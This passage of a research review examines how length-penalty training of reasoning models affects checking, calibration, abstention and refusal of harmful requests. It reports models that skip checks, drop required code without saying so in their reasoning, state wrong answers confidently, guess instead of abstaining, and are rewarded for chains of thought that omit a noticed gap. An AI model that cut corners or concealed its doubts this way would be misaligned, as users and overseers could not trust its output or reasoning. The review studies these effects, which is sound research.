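Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, since reinforcement learning tends to make distilled models more accurate even without a length penalty. In the early version of Arora and Zanette's paper, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 76.3% on GSM8K before training, 85.8% after training without a penalty (the control) and 79.5% after training with a penalty of α = 0.2. The penalised model was therefore 3 points more accurate than the original but 6 points less accurate than the control. Ling and colleagues report no run without a penalty, so most of their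 10-point gain on GSM8K may come from the training itself. But their model achieved that gain with 593 tokens per answer, while Arora and Zanette's control used 1,283, so the saving in tokens looks real.

The baseline doesn't explain everything, because the penalty's effect also varied by model. Wang and colleagues' distilled 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks with or without the Kimi-style penalty, although it wrote 22% less with the penalty. The two Qwen3 models lost 6 and 9 points on the same benchmarks. After training without a penalty, the distilled model used more tokens than either Qwen3 model, which suggests that it had more it could cut without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues also suggest, when discussing another way of shortening reasoning, that the Qwen3 models' later steps matter more to their answers.

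The form of the reward may also matter. Ling and colleagues give a right answer of n tokens a reward of 1 + α ÷ √n, and a wrong answer 0. With α = 4, a right answer of 300 tokens earns 0.068 more than one of 600, while a right answer of 7,000 tokens earns only 0.008 more than one of 10,000. They argue that this pushes the model to shorten its answers strongly on easy questions and much less on difficult ones. With this reward, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.7% on the AIME, up from 54.7%, while writing 29% less. When they reran Arora and Zanette's method, the same model fell to 48.7% at a similar length.

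There are two reasons to be cautious about that explanation. Ling and colleagues trained only on GSM8K questions and cut off every response at 2,000 tokens, so training never compared a 7,000-token answer with a 10,000-token one. The AIME scores are also noisy. At the five mildest penalty strengths, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored between 28.0% and 33.7% with no consistent trend, even though each score was an average of three training runs.

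How quickly training shortens responses probably matters too. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) compares training under a fixed token budget with training under a budget that tightens gradually to the same final value. The gradual version was more accurate on a range of mathematics benchmarks. This fits Arora and Zanette's suspicion that at α = 0.4 the length fell too fast for the model to adapt. Wang and colleagues also propose giving extra weight to the shortest correct rollout in each group instead of penalising length, which raised average accuracy while shortening responses.

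### Shortcuts that a mathematics test can miss

A model can keep its benchmark score and still work less carefully on other tasks. The MATS researchers looked for this in their penalised Qwen3-4B, which roughly held its accuracy on the 2025 AIME, by testing it on two tasks unlike its training problems.

The first was the spelling count mentioned earlier, on a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant". The original model was right in 94% of 100 attempts, and after 100 training steps at α = 0.4 it was right in 84%. In half of its wrong answers, the trained model had judged the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. That is about 8 attempts in 100, close to the full 10-point drop.

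When the researchers told the penalised model to think step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it could still check carefully but had become less likely to do so unprompted. This is better than losing the ability, but it helps only users who know to ask. The evidence is modest, since the test used one text and the difference is about 2.3 standard errors. The researchers also compared the penalised model with the model before training, not with one trained at α = 0, so reinforcement learning itself may have contributed to the drop in checking.

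The second task was to refactor code, or reorganise it without changing what it does. The model had to move one method out of a class into a separate function and return the whole program. The researchers sampled 50 responses per problem from their most compressed model, and its success rate dropped sharply on two problems. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then often stopped, leaving out the methods that came after.

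None of the methods the model left out needed changing. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, the model's performance fully recovered. They conclude that it did the essential work and skipped only the copying. That is generous, because the request was for the full program, and a user who pasted the response over the old file would lose working code. The researchers also used a language model to search the chains of thought for signs of a decision to leave methods out, and it found none.

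The second result has less to do with checking than the first, because the penalty counted the tokens of the final answer as well as the chain of thought, so the model could also save tokens by leaving out code. A penalty on the chain of thought alone might not have this effect.

### Recovery from planted errors

No published study appears to have run the planted-error test from the previous section on a model before and after efficiency training. Zhao and colleagues ran similar experiments with altered numbers, but did not compare the same model before and after shortening its reasoning.

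Accuracy can't stand in for this test, as two invented models show. Both have a final accuracy of 90%.

| | First attempts that are right | Wrong first attempts that the model corrects | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before efficiency training | 80% | 1 in 2 | 90% |
| After efficiency training | 88% | 1 in 6 | 90% |

The two models score equally well on a benchmark, and the second costs less to run. But the second makes fewer errors and corrects a smaller share of them. This would matter when an error comes from elsewhere, such as a wrong figure in the user's question or a faulty result from a search tool. Making fewer errors of its own wouldn't help the second model there. If the models corrected these outside errors as often as their own, the first would recover in half of the cases and the second in a sixth.

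A fair test has to account for the two models writing differently. Researchers could insert the same wrong step, such as "17 × 4 = 58", into a chain that the original model wrote and have both models continue it. The shortened model would then be continuing text unlike its own, which might make it check more than usual. If each model instead continued its own chain, the error would appear in different contexts. Running both versions would show whether the result depends on this choice. Researchers could also tell the shortened model to check its work in some runs, as in the spelling test, to see whether it has lost the ability to check or only the habit.

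## Do shortened models state wrong answers with more confidence?

Shortened models may state wrong answers with more confidence, but no published study appears to have measured the same model's calibration before and after efficiency training. In the closest experiment, researchers removed the alternatives and backtracking from a model's chains of thought, and the model became much more overconfident while its accuracy barely changed. However, some studies report that models become more overconfident when they reason longer.

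### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Besides using the stated percentages and token probabilities mentioned in the first section, researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 responses to 17 × 24 give 408, the agreement is 70%. Of the three measures, a stated percentage is closest to what an ordinary user sees. Token probabilities require access to the model's internals, which many commercial developers don't give, and repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed.

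The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions:

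| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |

Before efficiency training, the model gets 72 of 100 answers right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.09. Suppose that after training it still gets 72 right but states 95% confidence every time. Its ECE rises to 0.23, and the number of wrong answers given with 95% confidence rises from 10 to 28. A benchmark that records only accuracy would show no change.

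A model that states 72% confidence for every answer and gets 72% of them right has an ECE of 0, but a reader can't tell which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. In the example, AUROC is about 0.62 before training and 0.5 after.

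ECE also changes when accuracy does, even if the model expresses confidence in the same way. Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model lost 5 points of accuracy on MATH500 at α = 0.2. If it had stated 95% for every answer before and after training, its ECE would have risen by the same amount, from 0.017 to 0.067. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B more accurate and so narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without repairing the calibration itself.

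The result can depend on how confidence is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared models that take images and text, with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning worsened the calibration of a score based on token probabilities in most settings, in one case raising the expected calibration error from 0.047 to 0.200. But it improved the calibration of agreement across samples in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. A study of shortened models that used only one measure could miss an effect or get its direction wrong.

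### What is known about trained models

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines how training changes a model's confidence, but none of the training it covers penalises length, so it does not directly answer this question. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on mathematics problems in three ways: imitation of a larger model's correct solutions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a larger model supplies the target probabilities for each token. They measured confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities concentrated on a few possible next tokens.

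Reinforcement learning made the model's confidence before reasoning a poor guide to which problems it would solve, lowering the average AUROC from 0.59 to 0.32, which is worse than chance. But its confidence over a finished chain became informative. When Li and Du's team sampled many solutions to each problem, voting among only the most confident tenth gave an average accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 57.4% for voting among all of them. Right and wrong chains looked alike at the start and diverged only after the model had committed to an approach. A much shorter chain might give them less time to diverge, though this is untested.

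On-policy distillation had a worse effect, making wrong solutions more confident than right ones in the later part of the chain. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found that this kind of distillation improves accuracy but leaves models severely overconfident. Training can therefore damage calibration while raising scores, even without a length penalty, so measuring calibration requires a control run at α = 0, just as measuring accuracy does.

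The MATS researchers included such a control when they tested penalised models on ordinary chat. They used 100 single-turn conversations from WildBench, a set of real user requests, to compare Qwen3-4B's answers after 100 training steps at α = 0.4 with its answers after 100 steps at α = 0. A judge model saw only the answers and looked for confident hallucinations, confusion, hostile tone and the wrong amount of information. The results for the two models were very similar.

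This is mildly reassuring, but 100 conversations are too few to detect any but a large change. If the control model had hallucinated confidently in 10 answers and the penalised model in 18, the difference would still be less than two standard errors. A judge without an answer key may also miss some confident errors, especially in specialised subjects.

There is better evidence that efficiency training removes words that express doubt. *ExpThink* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for compressing chains of thought, cut a group of words and phrases such as "But", "Wait", "Hmm" and "Not sure" by 78.8%, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The number of reasoning steps fell by 63.1%, so these words also became rarer per step. *ExpThink* calls the removed hedging and backtracking unnecessary. The rise in accuracy doesn't establish this, because nearly half of the answers were still wrong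 and the removed words may have signalled doubt about some of them.

A shortened model may express less doubt without being more confident internally. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training a model on long reasoning examples made it hesitate and question itself more in writing, without a matching drop in its internal confidence. If that hesitation is partly a stylistic habit, training models to think less may partly undo it. The same paper found that distillation made models sound more decisive while lowering their token-level confidence.

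### Removing backtracking from the text

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They asked models to answer a question and then pick one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". They then had GPT-4.1 remove one kind of content from the chains of thought of a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and had the model answer from the edited versions. The questions came from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which test factual knowledge, so reasoning makes little difference to accuracy.

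| Chain of thought | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without phrases of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

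Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning did not change accuracy, but it raised the expected calibration error to about the level seen with no reasoning. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" also made the model overconfident, but its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and its answers were generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%.

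The edit was harsher than efficiency training. GPT-4.1 kept only the parts that supported the final answer, so the model had to rate a conclusion after reading a one-sided argument for it, and its high rating isn't surprising. Efficiency training also favors one-sided reasoning, because short correct responses are often those in which the first attempt succeeded, but even Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty left about a third of the backtracking in place. Training also teaches the model to write the shorter text itself, whereas here the model had to continue from text that another model had edited. The experiment therefore makes the worry plausible but doesn't show how large the effect would be.

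Yoon and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. However, the published results for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to those for another model, QwQ, on every measure. This is probably a copying error, and it puts up to six of the 36 comparisons in doubt. The other models still show the pattern. For example, the expected calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.042 for the distilled model built on Qwen2.5-32B.

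### When the same model thinks for longer

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that models became more overconfident when they reasoned more, the opposite of what one would expect if cutting reasoning made them overconfident. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, commercial models released between December 2024 and February 2025, on five sets of questions ranging from school science to graduate-level research. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The increase in overconfidence across low, medium and high amounts of reasoning was clearest on the questions they got wrong.

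Part of that growth could come from reasoning that corrects the doubtful errors and leaves the confident ones. Suppose a model with little reasoning gives 20 wrong answers, 10 at 90% confidence and 10 at 60%, so its average confidence when wrong is 75%. With more reasoning it corrects 8 of the doubtful ones. The 12 errors left have an average confidence of 85%, although the model is no more confident about any of them. The same effect would make a shortened model look better than it is. If it stopped correcting its doubtful errors, its average confidence when wrong would fall even as the number of wrong answers rose. Counting confident wrong answers per 100 questions avoids this problem.

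The kind of extra reasoning matters too. Mei and colleagues added a second pass to look for flaws in the chain of thought and then state a confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yoon and colleagues forced their models to continue reasoning by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished chain, and found no reliable improvement.

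*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) is weaker evidence than its title suggests, because it measures how well a model judges other people's certainty about climate science. A model could do that badly and still judge the reliability of its own arithmetic accurately. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked it to guess whether the scientists had marked each one as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model increasingly overrated the scientists' confidence as its thinking budget grew. At its best budget it was right 45.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and with web search it reached 88.3%.

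The third study, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026), supports its own title even less. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, on 47 trick questions under four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. The average confidence below is the model's accuracy plus the reported gap between its confidence and accuracy.

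| Amount of reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap, in points | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 | 0.015 |

The model was nearly certain whether or not it reasoned. Reasoning raised its confidence by about three points and its accuracy by 19 to 28, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was widest when it didn't reason. The ECE values can't be right, because a weighted average of the gaps in each bin can't be smaller than the overall gap. The first ECE should be at least 0.49. Only 574 of the study's 1,368 responses were usable, and the excluded ones included responses that hedged. These results are weak evidence, but they fit better with the idea that less reasoning means more overconfidence than with the idea that more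 reasoning does.

Only Mei and colleagues' result is therefore clear evidence against the worry that shortened models state wrong answers with more confidence. It doesn't settle the question, because a reasoning budget changes how long a fixed model thinks, while efficiency training changes the model. At a low budget, the model still bases its confidence on the text it has written, in the way it learned before. Efficiency training can also change how the model does this, for example by teaching it to state an unchecked result as firmly as it used to state a checked one.

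Comparing responses that naturally differ in length is also a poor substitute for testing shortened models. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains on science questions came with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, but this is probably because models write more on questions they find hard, and training a model to write less doesn't make the questions easier.

Arora and Zanette's reward penalizes length and has no term for confidence. For a right answer of average length, with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens and α = 0.4, adding a 10-token remark such as "I have not verified the second product" lowers the reward by about 0.001. Adding a 500-token passage that tries an alternative lowers it by about 0.05. This suggests that training would give the model little direct incentive to drop a short admission of doubt from its final answer, but a much stronger one to drop the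 long detours, whose removal did the most damage to calibration in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

### Does voiced doubt predict errors?

Losing expressions of doubt matters less if they were never a good guide to whether the answer was right. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) collected 15,282 responses on six benchmarks from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, about half of them reasoning models. They had GPT-4o label each response for nine behaviours, then compared the accuracy of responses with and without each behaviour.

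Between 25 and 85% of reasoning models' responses expressed doubt, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4 to 28% of other models' responses. Responses that expressed doubt were right less often, by 14 percentage points on text questions and 16 on questions with images. This could be because doubt is a useful warning of a wrong answer, or only because it is more common on hard questions. Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared responses to the same problem. In reasoning mode, the accuracy of responses with and without doubt differed by less than one percentage point. For this model, doubt helped identify hard problems but not which attempts at a problem were wrong.

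Calibrated confidence was strongly related to being right. GPT-4o labeled a response as calibrated when the certainty the model expressed matched the strength of its reasoning. On text questions, 99.6% of the responses with this label were right, compared with 20.0% of those without it. On image questions, the figures were 98.8% and 26.7%. Reasoning models received the label about as often as the other models did.

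Those gaps are probably inflated, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it judged each response, and a judge that knows an answer is wrong will readily label the response overconfident. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that responses that were right by luck rarely got this label, which suggests that the label depends on more than the final answer. But GPT-4o also decided which responses were lucky. The result for voiced doubt is less vulnerable to this bias, because whether a response voices doubt depends mostly on its wording.

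Self-correction was a better indicator than expressed doubt of whether an answer was correct. When Qwen3-4B answered the same problem several times in reasoning mode, responses in which it revised an earlier step were correct 27 percentage points more often than those in which it didn't. This is a correlation, and knowing the answer may have affected the self-correction labels too. But it suggests that if training removed a small model's corrections, readers of its chain of thought would find it harder to judge whether an attempt succeeded than if training removed its "I'm not sure".

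## Do shortened models still say when they do not know?

Some shortened models recognise unanswerable questions less often than before, while others do so about as often or slightly more. The large drops were in models with 1.5 billion parameters, and it isn't clear that the shortening caused them. When training also rewards a model for abstaining correctly, it abstains more often even as its reasoning gets shorter.

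A model may have reason to abstain because a question leaves out necessary information, such as the price in a question about total cost, or because the model can't find an answer that exists. These cases call for different abilities, and studies of shortened models mostly test questions with missing information.

### When a guess pays

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing pays, as the first section explained. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. (Here λ no longer stands for the Kimi Team's length term.) If the model has a probability q of being right, the average reward for answering is

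q − λ × (1 − q)

Abstaining still earns 0, so answering pays only if

q > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

The model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50% with λ = 1, or above 75% with λ = 3. The table gives the average reward for answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

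A model with a 60% chance should therefore answer if λ is 1 and abstain if λ is 3.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the threshold also sets a minimum accuracy. If λ is 3, a model that knows its true chances and follows the rule will be right on at least 75% of the questions it answers. This guarantee doesn't hold for an overconfident model. If it estimates a 90% chance of being right when the true chance is 60%, it will answer and lose 0.6 points on average. So if shortening makes a model overconfident, it will also abstain too rarely, even under a penalty for wrong answers.

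A length penalty by itself doesn't make abstaining worthwhile. Under Arora and Zanette's reward with α = 0.4, a right answer of average length earns 0.8, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, so guessing is still better than abstaining. If wrong answers also lose λ, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above λ ÷ (0.8 + λ). For λ = 1, that threshold is 56%, compared with 50% without the length penalty. Some rewards also penalize wrong answers for their length. Under these, a short abstention earns more than a long wrong answer, but a short guess earns even more on average.

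Telling models about a penalty for wrong answers does little to make them abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, offered 11 commercial and open models the option to abstain and stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a similar result with models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 nano. On a normalised scale where always abstaining scores 0, GPT-5 nano averaged −0.69 on very hard exam questions when the penalties were high. Its score rose to about 0 when the researchers applied an abstention threshold to its stated confidence, so the model could have avoided most of the loss by acting on that confidence.

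How often a model abstains can depend far more on the wording of the prompt than on the stated threshold for answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate can therefore reflect the prompt rather than the model's judgement, so comparisons of models before and after shortening need to use the same prompt.

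### Unanswerable questions before and after shortening

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared each shortened model with the model it came from, using the same prompts, sampling settings and automatic judge for both. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One test, from the FaithEval benchmark, gives the model a passage and a question that the passage can't answer, and measures how often the model says so. The table shows some of the pairs.

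| Starting model | Shortening method | Tokens before | Tokens after | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1 | 1,125 | 395 | 51.0% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Thinkless | 487 | 691 | 53.2% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1 | 373 | 362 | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 523 | 373 | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | O1-Pruner | 497 | 383 | 67.4% | 73.0% |

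L1, from Aggarwal and Welleck, trains a model to reason to a target length, and the version discussed here trains it to match that length exactly. Thinkless uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to reason at length, and O1-Pruner fine-tunes a model to reason more briefly.

The published rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 questions. If so, the fall for L1 on DeepScaleR is more than five standard errors. The rise on Qwen3-8B is only a little over one, and a second version of L1 scored 76.2% on the same model, so the safest reading is that nothing changed there.

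The result for Thinkless looks just as bad, but its responses on this test were longer than the original model's, so less reasoning can't explain why it recognised fewer unanswerable questions. The training is a more likely cause, since reinforcement learning on questions that all have answers never rewards a model for saying that a question has no answer. Training may also explain the result for L1, whose reward counts an abstention as a wrong answer. To find out how much of the fall is due to shortening, researchers would need a control like Arora and Zanette's α = 0 run, but Zeng and colleagues compared the shortened models only with the originals.

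One result suggests that length alone matters little. When Zeng and colleagues added "Be concise." to the prompt, DeepScaleR's rate fell only slightly, from 51.0% to 48.8%. But its responses shrank by only 8%, so this tested only a small reduction in length.

The measure covers only questions that have no answer, so a model that abstained on every question would score 100%. A small rise in the score may mean that the model has become better at spotting missing information, or only that it has become more reluctant to answer.

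Training a model to think less can affect its refusal of harmful requests differently from its ability to admit ignorance. L1 lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on 400 harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%, but did not make it worse at recognising unanswerable questions. DeepScaleR's refusal rate barely changed, from 21.5% to 20.3%. Human labels agreed with the automatic safety judge on about 90% of a sample of 513 responses, so Qwen3-8B's 10-point fall is probably real.

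Zeng and colleagues also tried to shorten reasoning without these losses. From two general collections of preference data, they kept the pairs in which the better response was also the shorter one, then used preference training to make such responses more likely. On Qwen3-8B, this shortened the reasoning on standard benchmarks by 19.3% and left mathematics accuracy unchanged. The model's recognition of unanswerable questions fell by 0.8 points and its refusal rate by 3.8 points. On the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, recognition of unanswerable questions rose from 60.2% to 63.4%, while responses on that test shrank by more than a third. The method compresses reasoning more mildly, though, and on two years of the AIME the trained Qwen3-8B wrote 4 to 7% more than before.

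### Noticing a gap and then answering anyway

Shorter reasoning might even help a model abstain, because reasoning models often detect that information is missing and then continue to an answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a judge model to check the chain of thought for such detections. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with ordinary GRPO on questions with missing premises. After training, it detected the missing information in 77.8% of these questions but abstained on only 63.6%, so it detected the problem but still answered in about one question in seven. A 14-billion-parameter distilled model detected it in 64.7% and abstained on 52.7%. Before this training, the two models had abstained on about a fifth of the questions.

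Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* that, on unanswerable questions, the first sentence about missing information came within roughly the first quarter of the chain of thought. After that, the models often made up a plausible value and calculated with it. If a question left out the number of students on a campus, for example, a model might assume a typical number and go on to a definite answer. The models also tended to write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, whereas the 83 people in an experiment spent about as long on both.

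Cutting the reasoning after the model recognises that it lacks the answer would remove the part where it goes on to produce one anyway. On these questions, short reasoning goes with correct abstention, whereas on hard mathematics problems it often means the model missed a correction. Training for shorter reasoning could therefore improve abstention but damage self-correction.

### A reward for stopping at the gap

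To use this, Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward they call SURE:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × a − 0.5 × (N − k) ÷ N

Here a is 1 if the model gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. N is the number of sentences in the chain of thought, and k is the position of the first sentence that a judge model identifies as saying something is missing. If the judge finds no such sentence, the last term is 0. The table applies the formula to four invented responses to an unanswerable question. In the first three, k is 10.

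| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stops after 12 sentences and abstains | 0.92 |
| Continues to sentence 40 and abstains | 0.63 |
| Continues to sentence 40 and answers with an invented figure | 0.13 |
| Never mentions the gap in 40 sentences and answers | 0.50 |

A correct abstention always earns more than 0.5 and a wrong response never does, so answering an unanswerable question quickly never earns more than abstaining. But the last two rows show that a response that mentions the gap and then guesses earns less than one that guesses without mentioning it. On questions where every rollout ends in a guess, the reward therefore favours chains of thought that don't mention the gap. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

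The SURE experiments used three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, trained on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. The comparison rewards, used on the same models, were correctness only and correctness minus a plain penalty of 0.0001 for each token above a minimum length. All three rewards counted a correct abstention as correct. On average, SURE raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained by 17.5 points over the starting models (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points with SURE, 9 with the plain penalty and 2 with correctness only. The average chain of thought on unanswerable questions shrank from 1,261 tokens to 591 with SURE, 243 with the plain penalty and 1,170 with correctness only.

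The results for individual models on school mathematics problems are less favourable to SURE. Each cell shows accuracy on answerable questions, then the abstention rate on unanswerable ones.

| Model | Correctness only | Plain length penalty | SURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 75.2%, 69.1% | 72.5%, 71.1% | 72.9%, 79.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano (4B) | 73.8%, 71.8% | 73.0%, 66.0% | 71.8%, 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.8%, 72.8% | 62.8%, 87.2% | 76.2%, 72.6% |
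| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.6%, 69.8% | 68.2%, 69.2% | 70.6%, 63.0% |

Phi-4-mini was the only model that abstained most often after SURE training. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse on both measures after SURE training than after correctness-only training. On a broader benchmark of unanswerable questions, the 4-billion-parameter models abstained on 77% of the questions that mostly lacked information after SURE training and 85% after correctness-only training, up from 69% before training. SURE kept their accuracy on the matching answerable questions at 72%, while correctness-only training lowered it to 69%.

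The reward for correct abstention, which all three versions share, probably accounts for most of the improvement. The efficiency term in SURE mainly saved tokens, though it also preserved correct answers on the broader benchmark. This result is more modest than the paper's title suggests, but it is still useful because it shows that models can write half as much as they originally did and abstain more often.

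Averaged over the four models in the table, training with the plain length penalty led models to abstain slightly more often than training for correctness alone (73% compared with 71%), but made them about 7 points less accurate on answerable questions. Qwen3-4B accounts for all of the extra abstention. Length pressure therefore doesn't have to suppress abstention if the training data include unanswerable questions and the reward counts "the question doesn't say" as a right answer. The efficiency training in earlier sections used only mathematics problems that had answers.

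A training set with 60% unanswerable questions also pushes a model toward abstaining, since a model that always abstained would be correct on 60% of it. Real users probably leave out essential information much less often than that. Longer training didn't always help. After 20 steps of SURE, Qwen3-4B was right on 95.4% of answerable questions and abstained on 76.6% of unanswerable ones, and it did worse on both after 200 steps.

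### Penalising wrong answers directly

Questions that are answerable but too hard need a different approach, because no label marks them as questions to decline. Researchers have therefore trained models with the scoring rule from the start of this section. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used λ = 1, so a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and compared this with a reward that also gives abstentions −1. The two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were chat models, not reasoning models. The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions, answered without access to documents.

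| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Abstention scored as wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Abstention scored 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abstention scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abstention scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

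When an abstention scored the same as a wrong answer, the models almost stopped abstaining and made more errors than before training. When abstaining scored 0 instead, Qwen2.5's share of right answers was 10 points lower than under the other reward, and its share of wrong answers was 58 points lower. Both models were right on about 60% of the questions they answered, above the 50% threshold for λ = 1. But on the hardest of the four sets, Llama was right on only about a third of the questions it answered, so it should have abstained more.

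In their Reinforced Hesitation experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each value of λ. On logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% wrong with λ = 0 and fewer than 2% wrong with λ = 1, where it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle. On difficult mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-4B's right answers fell by only about one percentage point at λ = 1, while its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 6.25%. At λ = 10, its wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but it abstained on 34% of the problems.

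The choice of algorithm can cancel the effect of this penalty's size, just as it can cancel the effect of a length penalty's strength. He and colleagues show this for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If a group contains 4 wrong answers and 12 abstentions, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and each abstention +0.58, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 3. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that groups with all three were rare. After removing the division, they trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to follow an accuracy target in its prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, which is below the 90% target.

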